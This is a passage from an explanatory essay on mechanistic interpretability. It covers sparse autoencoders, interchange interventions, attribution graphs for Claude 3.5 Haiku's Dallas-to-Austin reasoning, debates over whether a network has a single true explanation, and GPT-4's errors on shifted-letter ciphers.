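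The two numbers are confusing when studied separately, because the first is −0.5 for both wheels and handwriting, and the second is zero for fur. Each feature is clearly represented, but by a direction rather than a single unit.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the directions in a trained network beforehand. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Trenton Bricken and colleagues, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, applied the technique to language models in 2023. For a vector x, the autoencoder calculates

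f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one dictionary direction, and each number in f is the amount of that direction in x. The matrix W_enc calculates those amounts, the two b vectors are constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. There are usually many more directions than the layer has units. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

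with the dictionary directions held at a fixed length. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises every nonzero amount, and λ sets how heavily.

The example with three features shows why the second term is necessary. Because the three directions add up to zero, (1, 0) can be reconstructed perfectly either as 1 unit of fur or as 1.2 units of fur plus 0.2 of wheels and 0.2 of handwriting. The penalty is λ for the first description and 1.6λ for the second, so training favours the one with only fur. The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate the amounts. If λ is 0.2, for example, an estimate of 0.9 units of fur instead of 1 reduces the total loss from 0.20 to 0.19. Later versions use other penalties and activation functions, partly to correct this underestimation.

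Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network represents features as directions and that only a few are active at once. Training would produce a sparse description even of a network that didn't work this way.

The size of the dictionary also affects which parts researchers find. Ameisen's group wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a dictionary entry that was active in all of them, but there wasn't one. Each entry covered only some of the contexts, and the entries became more specific as the dictionary grew. A specific entry can also leave a gap in a general one, producing an entry for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. (These examples come from a related kind of dictionary, the transcoder, which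 has the same problem.)

### Swapping activations between runs

Researchers' choice of parts and labels gives them a hypothesis about how the network works. Causal abstraction, whose general theory Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is a standard for testing the whole hypothesis at once. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and pairs each variable with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables and on the paired parts of the network have matching effects.

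The interventions are usually interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces one part's activation with the value it had on a second input, called the source. She does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm, then compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

Networks A and B, which give the same answers for inputs of 0 and 1, are a small test case. The hypothesis is that the network computes "either input, but not both". The first hidden unit, h₁, stands for "either", meaning that at least one input is on, and h₂ stands for "both". The algorithm outputs 1 if "either" is true and "both" is false. An output above 0.5 from the network counts as 1.

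With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we swap h₂. In the algorithm, "either" stays true and "both" becomes true, so the output should change from 1 to 0. In A, h₂ rises from 0 to 1, and the output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which counts as 0, as predicted. In B, h₂ is 0 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1 and the hypothesis is false of B.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source, and with two units to swap there are 32 swaps.

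| Unit swapped | Number of swaps | Matches in A | Matches in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, as "either" | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| h₂, as "both" | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 32 | 100% | 62.5% |

Even 62.5% overstates the support for the hypothesis. In 8 of the 32 swaps, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the outputs match automatically. B matches in 12 of the other 24. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a network that gave the right output for every combination of true and false inputs scored only 81.25% because six swaps had the wrong effect.

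No choice of parts in B's hidden layer could make the hypothesis work, because the hidden units have identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so nothing in the layer distinguishes "both" from "neither". Pairing h₁ with "both" and h₂ with "either", for example, gives the same score. A different hypothesis, that h₁ means "only the first input is on" and h₂ means "only the second is on", passes all 32 swaps on B.

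In large networks, swapping a single unit can change several variables at once because of superposition. Suppose a layer stored A's two values as their sum and their difference. Swapping the sum or the difference alone would then change both variables, "either" and "both". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this by rotating the vector to separate the variables, swapping the activity along the chosen directions, and rotating it back. Its definition of accuracy is graded because a perfect match is unlikely in a network trained on a complex task. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular pairing of the algorithm's variables with the network's parts. The result also depends on the inputs tested. A's score of 100% covers inputs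 of zero and one, and the hypothesis doesn't define "either" for an input of 0.5.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Interchange interventions test an existing hypothesis, but for most of what a language model does, researchers have either no hypothesis or far too many. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to look for hypotheses, the same technique it uses to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In another example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first identify the state as Texas, or it may rely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

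The first step is to build a more readable stand-in for the model. In a transformer, attention moves information between words, and between the attention steps there are blocks of ordinary units, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), that process the information at each word. Ameisen's group replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a very large number of units and only a few are active at once, but it learns to imitate what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing activations at one place. If xˡ is the vector that enters layer l and yˡ is the output of the MLP there, the transcoder calculates

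aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over every layer k up to and including l.

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it passes a threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between yˡ and ŷˡ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active units. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, and on average 235 of them were active at each word.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add the exact difference between the MLPs' outputs and the transcoder's. They call these corrections error nodes. They also fix the attention at the values it had on that prompt. The resulting stand-in gives exactly the same output as Claude, though only for that prompt, and apart from the thresholds every effect in it is linear. The influence of unit s on unit t is therefore

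A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the paths that connect them. If a Dallas unit has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a Texas unit, it adds 0.6 to the Texas unit's input. The attribution graph shows these influences as arrows. Researchers remove the weak ones and group units with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, and units for the word "capital" activate units that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas units and the capital-naming units together activate units that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so it contains both the two-step route and the shortcut.

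All this describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and the others tested it by intervening on Claude itself, after they had fixed their labels and groups. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity fell in the Texas group but hardly changed in the group for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

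They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the units for California. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this.

The result is strong evidence that Claude can get from a state to its capital and that the Texas units are part of that route. It is weaker evidence of how much the route contributes when nobody intervenes, because Claude also has the shortcut. The researchers used strong interventions. They suppressed a group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, and some swaps with places that weren't American states needed an even stronger intervention. They also typically tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect.

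### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps more directly. Without error nodes, their best stand-in for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the model for 50% of a set of prompts, which left out words that the model got wrong or was very sure of. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. When a request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capitals,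 nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't explain why Claude refused.

The graphs also don't explain attention, because the method holds it fixed. For example, after a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, Claude completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

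The single arrows are fairly reliable. Across pairs of units, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the first unit had on the second in the real model. Long chains are less reliable because the differences between the stand-in and the model grow from layer to layer. The stand-in can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder at each layer contained Copenhagen and Denmark units that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated units, which makes the graph easier to read but hides this reinforcement. It is therefore much safer to use such a graph as a list of hypotheses to test than as a description of the model.

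### Circuits in 2026

Learned dictionaries cause many of these gaps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits need such dictionaries. They returned to the model's own units, studying subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked units by estimated effect on the answer and built a circuit from the highest-ranking ones.

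To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured m, the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. If the full model favours the right verb by 5 points, the averaged model by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. A second measure, completeness, is the same fraction calculated for the rest of the model with the circuit averaged out. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that it is enough for the task and nothing else does the job without it.

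A circuit of about 200 units came close to perfect on both measures, and it was as small as the smallest circuit the researchers could build from sparse autoencoders. Much of the gain came from using the units' activations before the MLP's last matrix mixes them together. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, and switching made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also repeated the Dallas task in Llama and found small sets of units for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these units' activations changed the answer.

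This weakens the claim that single units are usually the wrong parts, but it doesn't show that each unit has one meaning. A unit can have a clear role in agreement and unrelated roles elsewhere. Ameisen's group had found that transcoder units were substantially easier to interpret than single units, and both findings could be true. Using the model's own units has the clear advantage of leaving no reconstruction error.

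*ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically sorts and labels the units in attribution graphs, which Lindsey's group did by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Google's Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds directions without training a dictionary. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in that paper is the same kind of test as swapping Texas for California.

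*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders, left out the error corrections, and found that the pictures for 512 prompts stayed qualitatively the same. The paper concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for studying circuits, but similar pictures alone can't establish this, as the example of the two networks that drew the same skull shows.

### Matching the steps

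Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the explanation "either input, but not both" is behaviourally faithful to networks A and B. As an account of their hidden units, it is explanatorily faithful only to A.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition requires the intermediate activations given by the explanation to match the model's closely at each layer, for some range of inputs. Taken literally, this may be too weak. Ameisen's group warn that a transcoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately through a different mechanism, in which case the two would respond differently to an intervention. Elsewhere in their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for the causal structure to match at every stage, which is closer to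 what interchange interventions test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose four requirements for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, meaning about the network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling around it. They class explanations based on reading a system's chain of thought as system-level. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to real things. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this requirement because there is no aether, though it has the form of a causal explanation. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a chain of causes without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps. It must also be falsifiable. They don't claim that explanations that fail these requirements are useless.

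The Dallas explanation is clearly model-level, and it is falsifiable because Claude might not have answered "Sacramento" after the swap. It less clearly has the other two marks. It is ontic only if the transcoder's Texas units correspond to something in Claude, and the swap is good but indirect evidence that they do. Every error node is also a gap in the causal chain. By this standard, the explanation is still incomplete, although it is one of the best-known mechanistic explanations of a language model.

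### Concepts that people may not have

All of this work assumes that people could understand what a network has learned if they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on concepts that affect their behaviour but that people can't grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They present the principle as a conjecture, without an argument for it, and don't specify what makes an intelligence suitable or how to measure "most".

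There are reasons to doubt it. Lindsey's group report that even simple prompts involve enormous complexity, and that a faithful description of the mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. Labelling units is also hard, even for arithmetic addition, where researchers can check a unit against every possible sum. Ameisen's group at first thought a unit responded to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They ask how much worse their labels must be for subtler matters such as refusals. The successes are also a biased sample, because the methods look for parts that people can name and put the remainder into error nodes. If a network had concepts alien to people, some of them would probably end up in those nodes.

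Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and that biologists have made sense of many complicated systems this way. They also argue that researchers don't need to understand every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough. Their reply answers the objection that networks are too strange to understand better than the objection that they are too large. The curve circuit's 50,000 weights can be described in one sentence because the circuit is so regular, but a circuit for refusals may not be. Many of the known failures have ordinary causes, such as ignoring attention or using too small a dictionary, so they aren't evidence that networks use alien concepts.

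The answer may also depend on how much detail people want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rough, understandable account of how Claude finds state capitals already exists, but an account that predicted the exact probability of "Austin" might not be understandable.

### Explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook want to explain how a whole system is organised, not just one behaviour at a time. They criticise explainable AI for a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop a separate method for each audience and situation, such as LIME for comparing classifiers and counterfactual explanations for refused applicants. They accept that these methods work for their purposes, but argue that no collection of such results would reveal how the system's parts work together, which people need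 to know to predict its behaviour in new situations. They compare each method to an electroencephalogram, which measures the brain's electrical activity but can't reveal its structure. They want coordinated research like that in the life sciences, where investigators combine many instruments and revise a shared account of the whole system.

Their main example of the benefit is CLIP, a network trained to match images with the text that accompanies them online. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

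Kästner and Crook concede that this kind of research takes a lot of skill, money and time, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. Their examples also explain much less than a whole system. The curve circuit covers one function in the early layers of InceptionV1, and an attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen's group tried to go beyond single prompts by studying the connections between transcoder units that hold for every prompt, but found most of them hard to understand, apart from those for simple addition. The CLIP result suggests that a partial explanation may often be enough, since a fact about one kind of unit was sufficient to predict a whole class of errors.

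## Is there one correct account of what a network represents?

Two research groups could explain the same behaviour of the same network, with explanations that pass the same tests, and still disagree about what the network's parts represent. One group might be wrong in a way the tests missed, or the network might have no single correct explanation.

### The case for a single true explanation

Much work in mechanistic interpretability assumes that there is one correct account of what a network represents. Williams and colleagues call this assumption the "One True Decomposition", meaning that a network divides naturally into parts in only one way, regardless of the question being asked. They find it in a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, who describe a search for "the true, disentangled features", and in a survey by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who write of "carving neural networks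 at their joints".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this assumption. They hold that a network that generalises to new data contains an "ur-explanation", the ideal explanation of its behaviour on some set of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this ideal. Their argument draws on Hilary Putnam's claim in the philosophy of science that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true.

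They apply Putnam's argument twice. First, they treat the network as the theory and argue that it predicts new data so well that its internal structures must roughly correspond to structures in the world. Then they treat the researcher's explanation as the theory. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests for representation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

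The argument gives some reason to trust a very successful explanation, but it doesn't show that the ur-explanation is unique, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert in a single line. If two incompatible explanations predicted the activations equally well, the argument would support both, and they couldn't both be right. Its strength therefore depends on whether such rivals exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts she already has, what she wants to do, and how she measures precision. There could still be a single ur-explanation, just as one city can have many useful maps, but researchers can't infer that there is a single true explanation because one suits them.

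### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The most direct way to look for rival accounts is to list every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes "either input, but not both", as networks A and B do for inputs of 0 and 1.

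The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, with all other units and connections removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. The researchers then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value fitted the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

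They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for the units that carried it out. They tested two algorithms, out of the 56 formulas of limited depth that compute this function. They found 159 ways of pairing an algorithm's variables with units that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. A single network therefore passed as an implementation of two different algorithms, even though interchange interventions could distinguish A from B.

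Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with between two and five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect pairing, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. These counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped the largest circuits. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, but only up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging because a language model has to do many things with the same units.

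They count two explanations as incompatible even when the two differ only about where in the network the same algorithm runs. That is too strict, because if a network performs the same calculation in two places, as a backup, both explanations could be true and neither complete. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that circuits aren't unique and groups together those that share an interpretation. Grouping could reduce the 85 circuits to far fewer explanations, but it doesn't help with a single circuit that has hundreds of readings.

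Méloux and colleagues found a similar result for circuits in a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They separated its last few layers, which had three units each, fed them the activations that real images produced, and found 3,209 subnetworks in them that gave the right answers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This doesn't show how many algorithms the network could be running. The researchers grant that language models may be different, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

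Nobody can settle this by repeating the count on a language model, because even 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰. Federico Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally intractable, meaning that no known method for them stays fast as networks grow. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as scoring components one at a time. They may find a good circuit this way, but they won't learn how many others would have passed the same test.

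### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux's group matched variables to whole units. Because of superposition, researchers now usually apply a map to a layer's activations first and swap parts of the result. The map is normally linear, like a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without some such limit the test is almost uninformative, because under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it by choosing a suitable map.

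A small network illustrates the idea of the proof. It computes "either input, but not both", and its hidden layer has different activations for each of the four inputs. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, a sufficiently flexible map can turn the layer's activations into two copies of the input's number. The activations for (1, 0), for example, become (2, 2). We call the first number "either" and the second "both". Each number identifies the input, so we can work out the value of any variable from it.

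Now we swap "both" from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), which gives (2, 4). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can turn it back into any activations we like. The algorithm predicts an output of 0 after this swap, so we choose activations that make the rest of the network output 0. We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, and the network then passes every test.

The network would also pass as an implementation of the rival algorithm, in which the two numbers stand for "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on". That algorithm predicts 1 for the pair (2, 4), so we would choose activations that lead to 1. The network is the same in both tests, and the map performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

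The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Network B breaks the second assumption because its hidden units have the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map, however flexible, could make it pass as "either input, but not both". This limit probably doesn't apply to large language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely keep their inputs distinct before training.

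The researchers also trained maps by gradient descent to test whether the maps they had proved to exist could be found in practice. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to output whether the first two groups matched each other if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the scores for two algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%. One candidate algorithm, which simply copied the first group, stayed at around 50% with every map. The researchers attributed this to the limited size of their maps, but they did not demonstrate in practice what they had proved for that algorithm.

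The second task used Pythia, a family of language models of several sizes. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and has Kristi give something to somebody, and the model must supply the recipient's name, "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect when the models' weights were still random.

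These results go further than the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained Pythia model can't, so the claim that it supplies "Juana" by tracking the order of the names is false. But its random weights preserve information about the sentence, and the map can learn to turn that information into the right output. Researchers adopted interventions partly because a powerful probe can learn a task on its own, but a map trained to make the interventions succeed has the same problem.

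### Dictionaries that change from one training run to the next

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for a network's own parts without first proposing an algorithm, but the parts they find depend on the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries have more specific entries, an effect known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues point out that this is a problem only if one of the dictionaries has to be the true one. "City" and "American city" can both be accurate descriptions, just as a biologist can classify an animal as a dog or as a spaniel.

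That reply doesn't work for differences due to chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their entries. The dictionaries were the same size and served the same purpose, so neither the level of detail nor the researchers' aims can explain why they differed.

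Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the technique to transformers with random weights in the same year. When they labelled the dictionary entries and scored the labels automatically, the results were similar to those for trained transformers. Text is highly structured, and some of that structure remains after multiplication by random weights, so an entry can respond reliably to a recognisable kind of text even though the network has learned nothing. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that the network uses what the label describes. The swap from Texas to California in Claude is much better evidence, because the answer changed as the explanation predicted.

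### Interventions that open an unused path

Even a successful swap can mislead researchers about how a network normally works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which an intervention changes the output through a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

A network with one input, x, and three hidden units is enough to produce the illusion:

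h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs whatever number it receives. In ordinary use, only h₃ affects the output, because h₁ doesn't feed into it and h₂ is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and replaces some activations with those from a run on 3. She can swap a single unit or swap along a direction, such as the one that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Swapping along that direction adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂.

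| What she swaps | h₁, h₂, h₃ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| The equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |

Swapping the mix has the same effect as swapping h₃. The mix carries information about x because h₁ does, and it affects the output because h₂ can. But no single unit in the mix does both, and x never normally passes through it to the output. Removing the mix would also mislead the researcher, because that sets h₂ to −0.5 and the output to 0. She could discover the mistake by deleting both h₁ and h₂, which leaves every ordinary output unchanged.

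Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's group in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that explanations found in this way still let people predict and control what the network does. That is true in the example above, where anyone who knows about the mix can use it to make the network output any number. But the mix doesn't explain why the network output 1 when it received 1, which was the original question. The reply may satisfy an engineer who wants to steer a model, but it shouldn't satisfy someone investigating a past decision.

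*Position* (2026) lists this problem and calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers who swap activations assume that the swaps don't open dormant pathways and that the parts they target account for every causal path to the output. The paper mentions a well-known 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, which didn't state whether its circuit covered all the paths. Disclosing these assumptions would tell readers what to check, though it wouldn't make the assumptions true.

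### Ruling out explanations that merely fit

The obvious response to Sutter's result is to allow only linear maps. There is a reasonable case for this, since units work with weighted sums and so can directly use whatever a linear map extracts. Linear maps also make a better test because they give an untrained model a low score. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's improvement.

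However, networks may not always store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that uses a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, but it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. The lack of examples in language models is weaker evidence than it seems, since most researchers have looked with linear tools. Allowing only linear maps removes many spurious explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are true. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned some of the task themselves, and the mix of h₁ and h₂ is a linear direction, so the restriction doesn't exclude it.

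*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention can leave open where the network represents each variable. A stronger kind of causal abstraction requires each variable to have its own separate block of the network. This makes the explanation more specific but not necessarily unique, since the 159 pairings that Méloux's group counted already assigned variables to separate sets of units.

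Testing an explanation on new inputs is a better way to detect a map that has memorised its answers. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with another set. An explanation in which the model tracks the order of names should hold for any names, so this failure is strong evidence against it. The new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, because the same kind of map did well on new sentences that reused names from training. But new inputs can't help to choose between explanations that are already correct for every possible input. The function in Méloux's main example has only four possible inputs, each a combination of zeros and ones, and its thousands of explanations were correct for all four.

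Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can choose among the remaining explanations by preferring simpler ones. They ask whether we should dismiss an explanation because it involves one more unit than a completely different rival, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. Maps present the same difficulty, because a more complex map nearly always scores higher and nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a better score justifies. Simplicity is a good reason to use an explanation first, but it is evidence of truth only if training tends to produce simple mechanisms, which researchers would have to show separately.

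It seems more promising to ask what an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should justify every omission by showing that the missing parts don't affect the behaviour. Deleting h₁ and h₂ and computing the completeness score for circuits are both tests of this kind. Even if a circuit works on its own, it can't be the whole explanation if the rest of the network works equally well without it. Many of the 85 perfect circuits would therefore count as incomplete if they were backups for one another. This test wouldn't settle which of two readings of the same units is right. For that, Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as Martina Vilas and colleagues have proposed, following the example of cognitive neuroscience.

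Williams and colleagues would drop the demand for a single account in favour of explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A firing neuron can be one step in a larger mechanism and also a mechanism itself, made up of ion channels that open and close. Likewise, one way of dividing a network into parts may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

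Pluralism is a convincing answer to feature splitting, and probably to part of the dispute over clocks and pizzas, where some researchers describe single units and others describe groups of units. It is a weaker answer to Méloux and colleagues, who held the purpose and the level of description constant and still found rival explanations. They mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. If two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, people could likewise use whichever is convenient.

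Researchers have compared most rival explanations of a network on only a few inputs and interventions, which is too little evidence to accept them as equally correct. For example, an explanation based on income and another based on address may both fit every test run so far on a loan network. But they predict different results if someone blocks the network's use of addresses, so an auditor has a reason to run that test rather than accept both.

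## Which explanations do without internal representations?

If we could explain a network's behaviour without saying what its parts represent, it would matter less that people interpret those parts in conflicting ways. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) reports a mistake that makes a good test case. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was asked to decode a sentence written in a simple code. The correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 answered "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". One could explain this mistake by GPT-4's training, by what it had memorised, or by a series of calculations that nobody has labelled.

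### What the network learned to do

McCoy and colleagues argue that a language model's training task, predicting the next word of internet text, indicates where the model will succeed and fail. They compare this to explanations in biology. Clark's nutcrackers do better than scrub jays on tests of spatial memory, and we can explain this without examining either bird's brain. Nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried seeds.

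The code shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Shifting the letters back works for any message. McCoy and colleagues still predicted that models would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. By Bayes' rule, finding the most probable output for an input means finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one output fits a coded input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model estimates that factor imperfectly, the second factor can change the answer. Suppose the model puts the first factor at 0.9 for the correct name, "Annathon", and 0.1 for "Annabeth", and "Annabeth" is 20 times more common in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model favours "Annabeth".

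To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some of the words to make a less likely set, and then shuffled the words of that set to make a very unlikely one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder, but it is about 60 times rarer on the internet.

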